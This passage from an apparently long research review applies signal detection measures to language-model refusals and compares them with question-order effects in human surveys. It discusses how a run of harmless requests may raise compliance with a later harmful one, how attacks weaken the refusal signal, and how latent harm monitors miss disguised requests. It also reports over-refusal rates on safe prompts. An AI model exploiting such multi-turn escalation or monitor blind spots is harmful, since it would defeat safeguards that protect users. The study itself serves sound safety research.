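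d' has no finite value when a model has a perfect record, like Claude Fable 5.1's on benign prompts without standing instructions, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. The usual correction adds half a refusal to the number of refusals and one request to the total. With this correction, the highest d' a model can get is lower on smaller tests. A model that makes no mistakes on 8 harmful and 20 safe requests has a d' of 3.57, while one that makes no mistakes on 600 harmful and 250 safe requests has a d' of 6.02.

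### What system prompts change

The most direct application of these measures to refusals is *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026). Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote eight families of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Each family had a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each also had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones added when it applied, and the clearest also covered what to do in cases of doubt. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

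Ten open-weight models received the same 600 harmful and 250 safe requests under every prompt. The requests came from XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) received only 28 to 30 requests each because of cost.

The prompts changed readiness to refuse (the criterion) much more consistently than the ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones (discriminability). Gupta and Tanwisuth summarise this with partial eta squared, which is the variation one factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation no factor explains.

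| Factor | Partial eta squared for d' | Partial eta squared for c |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Prompt clarity | .014 | .188 |

The mean response criterion (c) was 0.302 when prompts put refusing first and 0.553 when they put answering first, and it was lower with refusing first in all 13 models. Clearer prompts lowered c from 0.506 to 0.435 and then to 0.363, while mean sensitivity (d'), which measures how well models tell harmful requests from safe ones, stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

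The contrast is smaller in the original units. Mean d' was 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under the evidence prompts, a gap of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for c. However, a change in c moves both refusal rates by its full amount on the z scale, while a change in d' moves each by only half. For a model at the study's averages, the gap in c means refusing 81% rather than 74% of harmful requests, and 7% rather than 4% of safe ones. The gap in d' changes the harmful rate by about 3 points and the safe rate by about 1, in opposite directions.

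Sampling noise also makes a shift in the criterion, c, easier to detect than an equally large shift in discriminability, d'. With H at 90%, FA at 10% and 300 independent trials of each kind in each of two conditions, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.19 for the change in c and ±0.39 for the change in d'. The data from the ten fully tested models are good evidence that prompts affect readiness to refuse, but weaker evidence that they don't affect discriminability.

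The frontier models' results provide little evidence for either conclusion. When Gupta and Tanwisuth limited the analysis of all 13 models to the same 28 requests, prompt family again had a larger effect on c (.215) than on d' (.060). But only 8 of those requests were harmful, so one changed reply moves the hit rate for a single prompt by 12.5 percentage points. The reported d' values of 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.88 for Opus 5.5 shouldn't be used to rank the models.

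System prompts also differ greatly from earlier user requests. Several of them explicitly tell the model to answer or to refuse, so we would expect its readiness to refuse to change. An earlier harmless question about the same topic contains no such instruction. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their findings extend to conversation history.

### The missing measurement

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report d' and c for refusals under different conversation histories. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) calculates both, but for models' predictions of their own refusals.

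Several studies provide part of the needed evidence. Jordan varied the history systematically but tested the 601 prompts in the plainly harmful category only by asking them directly. In the multi-turn sessions of *Beyond Over-Refusal*, DeepSeek-R1's full compliance with safe prompts fell from 70% to 56%. This is evidence about false alarms, but there is no matching hit rate for harmful prompts.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added long stretches of irrelevant text to agent tasks. With 200,000 tokens of random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to half that or less. However, padding differs from a series of answered requests. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so some of these refusals may have had nothing to do with safety.

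Measuring the history effect on both harmful and safe requests would fill the gap, because the changes in d' and c can be calculated from the changes in z(H) and z(FA).

### Is the criterion a form of acquiescence?

The algebra is the same, but a respondent who agrees with everything is making a mistake, whereas a model has to put its threshold somewhere. The best position depends on how common harmful requests are and how costly each error is. On the equal-width model, it is

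best c = ln[(safe requests ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of refusing a safe request ÷ cost of fulfilling a harmful one)] ÷ d'

If 1% of requests are harmful and fulfilling one is 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the best c is zero. If a run of harmless requests then halves the odds that the next one is harmful, the best c rises by ln 2 ÷ 2.56, or 0.27, close to the shift in the worked example. Some increase in compliance after a harmless history could therefore reflect a reasonable inference about the user. The inference would be poor if the user asked the harmless questions in order to make the model more compliant.

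Models adjust their criterion to base rates, at least in other tasks. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open-weight models whether German texts were by a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% were by an AI. The higher figure moved the criterion, c, by 1.19 on average but changed sensitivity, d', by only 0.14. Wherever c moved, it moved towards answering "AI". Five of the six models trained as assistants shifted further than an ideal observer would have. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Llama 3 had to pick out the harmful sentences in a list, and it found a larger share of them when the list contained more. It was not told a base rate, so it may have inferred one from the surrounding text. Both studies asked fairly small models to classify text, so they show only that models might adjust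 their refusals in the same way.

The criterion, c, also seems to combine a response style with a response set. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's data, model identity had a partial eta squared of .942 for c, so some models are much readier to refuse than others whatever the prompt. But in Laubrock's experiment, changing the order of the two answer options moved c by 0.78 on average. A value of c therefore describes a model together with a prompt, and only the part that persists across prompts resembles a stable style.

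The criterion c also depends on the test items. Suppose a researcher replaces the harmful requests in the worked example with more blatant ones, one standard deviation further up the scale. The same model with the same threshold now refuses 99% of them, and c falls from 0 to −0.5. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that criteria from benchmarks with different mixes of examples are not comparable. Comparing the same requests with and without a history avoids this problem.

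Refusals also vary more in form than answers on an agreement scale. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted replies into six types, including clarifying questions and safe alternatives, but counted only outright refusals as hits or false alarms. Their clarification prompts raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%. If a model responds to a harmful request with a clarifying question instead of refusing, H falls even though the model has supplied nothing harmful. This may partly explain why d' was lower under those prompts than under the answering prompts. The sorting is also uncertain, since a human rater agreed with the automated labels on only 72 of 105 replies from the frontier models.

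Models may refuse a request because it is unsafe or because they lack the knowledge to answer it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that both types of refusal begin with the same internal commitment to refuse, which then takes a form specific to each type. When a model refuses a safe request in a safety test, it could therefore be because it lacks the knowledge to answer.

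The assumption of equally wide curves is harder to check. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on factual questions with three small models, using the probability of an answer as the evidence that it was correct. If both curves had the same width, the slope would be 1, but it was between 0.52 and 0.84 in all 42 conditions. If harmful requests also varied more in apparent harm than safe ones, raising the threshold would lower z(FA) more than z(H), and the formula would give a higher d' even though discrimination had not improved. At a slope of 0.6, raising the threshold by half a standard deviation of the safe curve would add 0.2 to d'. That is about as large as the largest differences between prompt families that Gupta and Tanwisuth report as significant, and the answering prompts had the highest c and a relatively high d'. Gupta and Tanwisuth's fitted curves assume equal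 widths, which could be tested by measuring refusals at several thresholds.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Even with perfect measurements, we couldn't tell from H and FA alone why the criterion moved. If a conversation history makes every request look less harmful to the model by the same amount, both refusal rates fall exactly as they would if the model's threshold for refusing had risen. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from inside the model.

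In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. A model computes an internal state at each token it reads. The researchers compared the state at the last token of the user's request with the state at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply. At the end of the request, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to fulfil a harmful request or refuse a safe one. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

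They then altered the model's internal states and asked it whether the user's prompt could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Shifting the states for a harmless request in the direction associated with harm changed the answer to "Certainly". Shifting them in the direction associated with refusal made the model more likely to refuse such requests, but it generally still answered "No" to the question about harm. The second result is ambiguous, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. Still, it is hard to explain why the two changes led to opposite answers if the model represents harm and refusal as a single quantity. Some attacks on models' safeguards also weakened the signal for refusal but preserved much of the signal for harm.

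On this evidence, a model can fulfil a request that it internally represents as harmful, as would happen if only its threshold for refusing changed. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested the separation between recognising harm and refusing on 15 models, using requests that some models refused and others answered. It measured how closely the internal signal followed each model's own decisions. A score of 0 means that the signal carries nothing specific to the model, and a direct readout of the decision scores about 0.45. The signal scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, which supports the original finding.

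The signal for harm was slightly less accurate than the models' refusals when Mishra and colleagues reworded harmful requests to look innocent and safe ones to look alarming. The models refused a median of 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the safe ones, a d' of about 1.2. At the same false alarm rate, a monitor based on the signal at the end of the request caught only 23% of the harmful ones, a d' of about 1.0. So a model that complies with a disguised request may not have recognised the harm. Adding a persuasive justification to a request weakened the signal in all 15 models, so context can change the judgement of harm as well as the decision that follows. A history of harmless requests might also weaken the signal, which would make the model comply more often without any change in its threshold.

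## Question order effects in people and in language models

In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in and allow them to send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 37% said yes. When it followed a question about whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. Hyman and Sheatsley published the result in 1950. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) reports that Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a much smaller effect. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (Blutner and beim Graben, 2014) gives the later figures as 55% and 75%. The gap shrank from about 36 points to 20, almost entirely because more people accepted Communist reporters when that question came first.

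In September 1997, a Gallup poll asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, report that 50% called Clinton honest when his question came first and 57% when it came second. Gore's figure fell from 68% when his question came first to 60% when it came second. Gore therefore led by 18 points in answers to the first question and by 3 points in answers to the second.

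In both experiments the later answer moved towards the earlier one, which is called assimilation. A move away from the earlier answer is called a contrast effect. Both terms describe only the direction of the change, and each direction can have several causes.

### Even-handedness

One cause of assimilation is the norm of even-handedness, the belief that rival groups deserve the same treatment. An American who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters will find it awkward to deny Russian reporters the same access. Schuman and Ludwig proposed this explanation in 1983. It applies only if respondents accept the norm, favour one side, and don't think of fairness until they hear the second question.

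They had found the same pattern in a 1947 poll. Support for letting labour unions spend money on election campaigns was 23% when that question came first and 16% when it followed the same question about businesses. Support for letting businesses do so rose from 13% to 24% when that question came second.

Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 11 samples from ten countries. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, people again favoured unions, and support for business spending rose by 4 to 6 points after the union question. In Denmark and Taiwan, people favoured businesses, and support for union spending rose by 5 points after the business question. Respondents in Germany, Norway and Sweden had no clear favourite, and question order made no significant difference. The one exception was Iceland, where people favoured businesses but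 the business question did not change support for union spending.

These results are good evidence that respondents were trying to be fair. A general tendency to say yes would have raised support for both groups, but the effect raised support for whichever group people liked less and was absent where they had no preference. There is weaker evidence that fairness occurs to people only at the second question. If so, better-educated people might think of it sooner and show a smaller effect, but only 2 of 44 tests found a significant difference by education, about as many as chance would produce.

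The same data suggest that even-handedness and acquiescence are separate habits. Across the eight countries with data on national culture, the effect on the business question was larger in more individualistic countries, with a correlation of 0.82. Acquiescence, by contrast, was less common in individualistic countries in earlier studies that Stark and colleagues cite. A single tendency to agree would be unlikely to produce these opposite patterns, though the sample is only eight countries and the union question showed no significant correlation.

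### Contrast and what people take a question to mean

A well-known contrast effect appears in survey questions about abortion. In 1979, 61% of Americans said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Support was 48% when the question came after one about abortion when there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support in the birth-defect case was about the same in either order, at 84% and 83%.

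One explanation is that the earlier question changes the meaning of the later one. In ordinary conversation people don't ask for the same information twice. A respondent who has just answered a question about birth defects may assume the next question is about women with other reasons and leave birth defects out of the second judgement.

Schwarz, Strack and Mai tested this idea in 1991 by asking people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life as a whole. The two answers had a correlation of 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first, presumably because people then had their marriage in mind and included it in their judgement of their lives. In another version, the marriage question still came first, but an introduction presented the two questions as belonging together. The correlation fell to 0.18, seemingly because people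 took the general question to be about the rest of their lives. The same earlier question can therefore produce assimilation if people include its subject in the later judgement, or contrast if they exclude it.

Another explanation of the abortion result is perceptual contrast. A moderately heavy weight feels light to someone who has just lifted a very heavy one, and a reason for abortion may likewise seem weaker after a more compelling one. Both explanations hold only if people find a birth defect the more compelling reason.

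Stark and colleagues tested that requirement in 14 samples from 12 countries. People found a birth defect the better reason in 11 of the samples, and the order effect appeared in ten of those, although it was only marginally significant in one of the two American samples. The effect reached 21 points in Germany and was absent in Japan. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, people accepted the two reasons about equally, so neither explanation predicts an effect. But support for the woman who wants no more children still fell by 10, 11 and 3 points in those countries when the birth-defect question came first. In an earlier study by Bishop and colleagues, none of the respondents who explained their answer about this woman mentioned birth defects. The order effect is well established in many countries, but its cause is still uncertain.

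### Moore's four types

In a 2002 review of Gallup's split-ballot polls, Moore distinguished four types of order effect. In a consistency effect, two percentages move closer together when each question comes second, and in a contrast effect they move apart. In an additive effect both rise, and in a subtractive effect both fall. The table gives Wang and Busemeyer's figures for one example of each. These figures exclude people who gave neither answer, so the percentages for Clinton and Gore are higher than those above.

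| Type | Opinion | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Clinton is honest | 53% | 59% |
| Consistency | Gore is honest | 76% | 67% |
| Contrast | Newt Gingrich is honest | 48% | 41% |
| Contrast | Bob Dole is honest | 69% | 71% |
| Additive | Many white people dislike black people | 42% | 54% |
| Additive | Many black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
| Subtractive | Pete Rose should be eligible for the Hall of Fame | 66% | 54% |
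| Subtractive | Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame | 48% | 36% |

Clinton and Gore were both Democratic leaders, and Gingrich and Dole were both Republican ones. The questions were worded the same way, but Gore's lead over Clinton shrank while Dole's lead over Gingrich grew from 21 to 31 points. So neither the form of a question nor the similarity of the people it concerns is enough to predict the direction of the effect.

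The additive and subtractive examples don't fit the definitions of assimilation and contrast well. When the question about white people's hostility came second, 54% said "many" or "almost all". That is higher than the figure for either question when it came first, so the answers had not just moved towards those given to the earlier question. The baseball questions got fewer positive answers when they came second, so a survey that contained only the hostility questions might wrongly suggest that later questions attract more positive answers in general.

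### The QQ equality

Although order effects go in all these directions, they seem to follow a mathematical rule. Suppose one group answers question A and then question B, and another group answers them in the reverse order. In each group, some people will say yes to one question and no to the other. According to the QQ equality, short for "quantum question", the share of people whose two answers disagree is the same in both orders:

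P(yes to A, no to B) + P(no to A, yes to B) is the same whether A or B comes first.

The equality restricts only how often the two answers disagree, so the percentage of yes answers to each question can change with the order.

| Questions | Answers disagree, first-named person or group first | Answers disagree, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore | 22.1% | 22.5% |
| Gingrich and Dole | 40.3% | 40.6% |
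| White and black people's hostility | 17.9% | 19.8% |
| Rose and Jackson | 34.2% | 19.1% |

The first three pairs satisfy the equality within sampling error, even though they show three different types of order effect. Wang and Busemeyer expected the baseball pair to fail, because the equality applies only if nothing but the earlier question and its answer changes the context for the later one. In this poll, interviewers also introduced each player with some background, saying that Rose had faced charges of gambling on baseball and that Jackson had faced charges of taking money to fix the 1919 World Series, so respondents learned new facts between their two answers.

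Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on 72 datasets, 70 from national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people and two from laboratory experiments. It held closely across the datasets.

Wang and Busemeyer derived the rule from the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. In their model, a person's belief is an arrow of length 1. Each question has perpendicular yes and no axes, and one question's axes are tilted relative to the other's. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. Giving the answer turns the arrow onto that axis, and the probabilities for the next question are calculated from its new position.

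In their two-dimensional example, a person has a 70% chance of saying yes to Clinton if asked about him first, and a 96% chance of saying yes to Gore if asked about him first. The two yes axes are 45 degrees apart. After any answer to one question, the arrow lies halfway between the yes and no axes of the other, so the chance of a yes to the second question is 50% in either order and Gore's lead disappears. If the angle between the yes axes is θ, the chance that the second answer differs from the first is sin²θ, whether the first answer was yes or no. The angle is the same in both directions, so the answers disagree equally often in both orders.

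The two-dimensional version does not fit the actual poll. Among people asked about Clinton first, about 8% of those who said yes to Clinton then said no to Gore, while about 38% of those who said no to Clinton then said yes to Gore. In two dimensions these figures would have to be equal. The general model allows more dimensions, in which they can differ and the QQ equality still holds.

### Copying the first answer

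A much simpler model also satisfies the equality, as Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves. With probability r, a respondent repeats the first answer. Otherwise, the respondent answers the second question as if it had come first. Let u be the share who say yes to A when it comes first, and v the share who say yes to B when it comes first. If B comes second, then

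share who say yes to B = ru + (1 − r)v

The answers can disagree only when the respondent doesn't copy, so

share who disagree = (1 − r)[u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

Swapping u and v leaves this second expression unchanged, so the equality holds for any value of r. If u is 50%, v is 70% and r is 0.4, the two answers disagree 30% of the time in either order. When each question comes second, the yes rates are 58% for A and 62% for B, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, much as it did for Clinton and Gore.

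So the success of the QQ equality doesn't prove that people's judgements follow quantum rules. The equality also holds for a mixed population, in which some people copy often and others never do, as long as the mix is the same in both orders. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable.

Simple copying nevertheless explains people's answers poorly. It always pulls the two percentages together, so it can't explain contrast, additive or subtractive effects. It also predicts that the order effect will grow with the difference between u and v. Kang, Wang, Solloway and colleagues tested a model of this kind and found a correlation of only 0.04 between predicted and observed effects. The model also assumes that people's views on the two questions are unrelated unless they copy, but voters who trust Clinton are probably more likely to trust Gore anyway. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder defend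 a broader class of models with repeated choices as an alternative to the quantum account in *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments* (2018).

Asking the first question again after the second also tests the quantum model. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, pointed out that people should usually repeat their answer to a question even if another question comes in between. The standard quantum model can't easily explain both these stable answers and order effects, because an intervening question should make the original answer uncertain again. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, put 12 sets of issues to 325 people in this way and reported results that favoured the quantum prediction.

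Kang's analysis also provides a way to detect acquiescence that builds up between questions. Suppose people copy a yes with probability r₁ and a no with probability r₀. The difference between the two orders is then

disagreement with A first − disagreement with B first = (r₀ − r₁)(u − v)

If yes answers carry over more than no answers, the QQ equality fails whenever u and v differ. With u at 50% and v at 70% as before, if the respondent copies 60% of yes answers and 20% of no answers, the two answers disagree 34% of the time with A first and 26% with B first. Such a respondent would have a response set for agreeing, because a yes would make another yes more likely, while a no would have a weaker effect on the next answer.

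A single survey is a weak test of this. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the two disagreement rates differ by 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Under this model, r₀ and r₁ could therefore differ by about 0.25 in either direction. The close fit across 72 datasets is better evidence that people don't generally carry over a yes more than a no, although it depends on a model that leaves out most of what is known about order effects.

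### A model too certain to test

In language models, the effects of question order differ from those of the order of answer options within a question. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models, all of which favoured the last option. People show a similar tendency when they hear the options read out. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 telephone experiments and found that the effects mostly favoured the last option.

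Kang tested the QQ equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, using 18 question pairs. Ten came from past surveys, three were survey pairs with the names changed, and five were new. Kang asked the model the first question and recorded the probability of each answer, then inserted each possible answer into the conversation in turn, asked the second question and recorded the probabilities again. Weighting the second set of probabilities by the probability of each first answer gives the share of disagreement without sampling thousands of replies.

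The equality held for 5 pairs and failed for 13 by Kang's criterion. But the model's answers were nearly certain for 17 of the 18 pairs, with one option given a probability above 99% in most measurements. Its answers were still nearly certain for 7 of the 8 pairs tested with an instruction to answer as an average American survey respondent of a given year.

Such certainty makes the test uninformative. If every probability is close to 0 or 1, the two answers disagree either almost always or almost never, and a single reversed answer can decide whether the equality holds. One pair of questions satisfied the equality because the two answers never disagreed in either order. Yet with one question first, the model answered yes to both 39% of the time and no to both otherwise, and with the other first, it always answered no to both. This large order effect is consistent with copying, with the quantum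 model and with other explanations.

The result also depended on which arbitrary label each answer had. For the pairs with two-option answers, Kang had the model reply A or B and ran each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. On the Clinton–Gore questions, putting Clinton first made disagreement 56 points less common under one labelling and 92 points more common under the other. On the questions about racial hostility, almost all of the order effect came from one of the two labellings. Averaged over both, one answer moved by 22 points and the other by 19 in the opposite direction, whereas both percentages rose in people.

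Human percentages describe a population of people who disagree, while Kang's probabilities describe one model, which is more like asking the same person repeatedly. Combining different models or personas might produce a more varied population. But violations of the equality in opposite directions could cancel out in the average, so Kang recommends reporting the separate results as well.

Other models also give near-certain answers. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 19 models trained to follow instructions. In about two-thirds of the question pairs, they were at least 99% certain of their answer to the second question when it was asked alone. An earlier answer could therefore affect such a model considerably without changing its answer to the second question.

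### How a fixed first answer affects the next

Armstrong avoided part of this problem by measuring changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is 2.2, 99% is 4.6 and 99.9% is 6.9. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is therefore slightly larger than a fall from 90% to 50%, although it would almost never change the answer.

The experiment covered 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong chose 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians, and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each type of subject. Armstrong then paired each question with every other question about the same subject, in both orders, which gave 3,600 pairs. Each trial contained the first question, an inserted answer presented as the model's own, and the second question. Each trial had two versions, which differed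 only in one token, the inserted "Yes" or "No".

Armstrong calls the difference that this token makes the coupling:

coupling = log-odds of yes after a first "Yes" − log-odds of yes after a first "No"

Suppose a model gives an 80% probability of yes to "Is chess physically demanding?" after answering yes to "Is chess a sport?", and 60% after answering no. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and the coupling is the difference between them, +0.98. Coupling is positive when the second answer moves towards the first (assimilation) and negative when it moves away (contrast).

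Coupling measures only how the first answer affects the second. It does not capture the whole order effect, because no trial asks the second question alone. If asking the first question made a yes to the second more likely by the same amount whatever the first answer was, there would be an order effect but the coupling would be zero.

The simple copying model predicts that coupling is never negative, since a first "Yes" can only make a second "Yes" more likely than a first "No" does. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B, fits that prediction, with positive coupling in all its pairs. Changing its first answer changed the probability of the second answer by 71 percentage points on average. In the other 21 models, the average change was between 6 and 22 points, and all of them had some pairs with negative coupling. In 15 of the 19 instruction-trained models, most pairs were negative.

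Some negative coupling is sensible, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. But the logic of the questions can't fully explain the coupling, because the same questions gave different results in models before and after instruction training.

### One internal direction, used in opposite ways

To find out what carries the effect, Armstrong looked at the models' internal states at the first answer. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the state after "No" from the state after "Yes" to get a direction. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model. This relationship was weaker but still present after Armstrong controlled for how similar the questions were.

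Armstrong averaged the directions over many questions to get a single direction for each model, shared across subjects as different as foods and professions. Armstrong then removed the information along this direction by fixing the value along it at the average for ordinary text. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-trained models. The models seem to record a yes or no in much the same way whatever the question is about.

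The effect of this record on the next answer is less consistent. In another experiment, Armstrong pushed the internal state towards "Yes" along the shared direction and observed whether the next answer moved towards yes or no. The table compares three base models with versions that had further training.

| Base model | Version after further training | Pairs with positive coupling, before and after | Questions on which a push towards "Yes" favours no, before and after |
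|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63% → 44% | 21% → 43% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | 74% → 52% | 0% → 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74% → 12% | 0% → 96% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 93% → 48% | 0% → 49% |

In every case, training made positive coupling less common and reversed the effect of the shared direction on more questions. The two versions of Qwen3-4B share a base model but differ greatly, so the details of the training must matter. Bhatt and Ivanova found that instruction training weakened a model's general leaning towards yes or no without reversing it. Here, training reversed many order effects, which suggests that a model's response style doesn't reliably predict how its earlier answers will affect later ones. Three base models are too few to show how common this is.

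The system prompt alone can have a similar effect. In the main experiment, Armstrong told the models to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Under that prompt, 12% of the pairs had positive coupling in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, compared with 81% when the system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant. The parts of the model that had carried the effect under the survey prompt pushed in the opposite direction under the assistant prompt. In the other five models Armstrong tested this way, the same parts worked in much the same way under both prompts.

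Kang tested only one model, the one that changed so much in Armstrong's experiment. For one pair of questions from 1979, the order made almost no difference to how often the model disagreed under a neutral instruction, but it made a difference of 100 points when the model answered as a survey respondent. Armstrong's experiment makes such a change less surprising and is a reason not to treat Kang's model as typical. It also means an order effect measured in a simulated survey may not apply to the same model when it works as an assistant.

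The shared direction has some connection with acquiescence. Removing it left at least 90% of answers to single questions unchanged in 16 of the 19 instruction-trained models, provided that Armstrong did not remove it from the first token of the text. But only 66% of answers were unchanged in Qwen3-4B and 60% in Qwen3-1.7B. In those two models, the same direction seems to carry both the effect of an earlier answer and part of the general tendency to say yes or no. Armstrong compares the finding with earlier evidence that a single direction controls refusal, but does not establish whether the two directions are related.

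Armstrong's inserted answers may also exaggerate what happens in real conversations. A model that is almost certain chess is a game would hardly ever say it isn't, but Armstrong inserts that answer in half of the trials on that question. Kang's method gives such unlikely answers very little weight, while the coupling counts both answers equally. Answers that a model wrote itself, or longer answers with reasons, might have different effects. All these experiments concern short judgements, whereas the foot-in-the-door effect, in which doing a small favour makes people more willing to do a larger one, concerns requests.

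Some order effects in people are large, but they matter less for comparisons between groups than their size suggests. Stark and colleagues compared countries' percentages when a question came first with those when it came second, and found correlations between 0.91 and 0.99, so either order would have ranked the countries almost identically. Language models may be less consistent, because the same first answer can push one model towards yes and another towards no. The order used could therefore change which of two models appears more agreeable, which is one reason to vary it in tests that compare them.

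## What survey research predicts about a request that follows benign ones

Survey research supports several conflicting predictions about how a language model will respond to a harmful request that follows harmless ones. A model might comply with a particular harmful request 25% of the time when asked directly. Answering a few harmless requests first could raise that rate, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which finding carries over from people to models.

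A stable response style affects compliance equally whether or not benign requests came first, so it predicts no difference between the two cases. The biases that researchers measured with separate, independent questions therefore don't help to predict whether earlier requests change compliance. Only a response set that the conversation itself produces could cause such a change.

### Repeating the last act

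The simplest response set is repetition, as in the copying model that Kang analysed for pairs of survey questions. For requests, let r be the probability that the model repeats what it did on the previous turn instead of deciding afresh, and p the probability that it complies when asked directly. If it always grants the earlier request, then

compliance after a granted request = r + (1 − r)p

With r = 0.1 and p = 0.25, the probability of compliance is 0.1 + 0.225, so compliance rises from 25% to 32.5%. If the model had refused the earlier request, only the second term would remain and compliance would fall to 22.5%. The difference between these two compliance rates is r for any target request.

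The rise is r(1 − p), so it is largest for requests that the model almost never fulfils. A change in the criterion would produce a different pattern. The table compares copying with a change in the criterion that has the same effect on a request with 25% direct compliance.

| Asked directly | After a granted request, copying | After a granted request, higher criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
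| 25% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 85.6% |

Requests that the model nearly always refuses are therefore the best test of blind copying. A model seems very unlikely to fulfil a tenth of the worst requests just because it had answered a question about cooking, so if copying happens at all, r probably depends on the request.

A model may also copy its previous answer at different rates after a grant and after a refusal. A model that copied only its grants would comply 32.5% of the time after granting a request and 25% after refusing one, and so would have a response set for complying.

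### Inferring who is asking

A run of harmless requests can also be evidence about the user's intentions. Suppose 10% of users have bad intentions and make harmful requests half the time, while the other 90% make them 1% of the time. A user's first request then has a 5.9% chance of being harmful. After five harmless requests, the user is much less likely to have bad intentions, so the chance that the next request is harmful falls to 1.2%.

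A model that took a user's earlier harmless requests into account would need stronger signs of harm before it refused. It would comply more often with harmful requests and with safe requests that sound harmful, because it can't distinguish perfectly between them. The effect should grow with each harmless request, whereas simple copying depends only on the last turn. The effect should also depend on what the user asked, not on how the model replied.

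The nearest evidence that models use base rates this way comes from Laubrock's experiment on telling AI texts from human ones, which stated the share of AI texts outright and did not involve harm or refusal. When that share rises from 20% to 80%, the odds that a text is AI-written rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal observer's log-odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77. Models that had only been pretrained moved by 6% to 51% of that amount. After further training, five of the six models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount.

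If assistants treated a harmless conversation in the same way, they would become less cautious than the evidence justified. However, a conversation doesn't state a base rate, so the model would have to infer one. The shift also depended on wording. In the assistant model Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt gave the share of human texts first. Laubrock adds that the trained models' log-odds were more extreme in general, so part of the apparent overreaction may reflect that difference in scale.

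### From answers to favours

Question order experiments measure how people answer questions, but social psychologists have separately studied how one request affects whether people agree to the next. In 1966, Freedman and Fraser reported the foot-in-the-door effect, in which granting a small request makes people more likely to grant a larger one. In 1975, Cialdini and colleagues reported the door-in-the-face effect, in which refusing a large request makes people more likely to grant a smaller one. According to Jordan, 50.0% of people in Cialdini's original field experiment granted the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those asked only for the smaller one.

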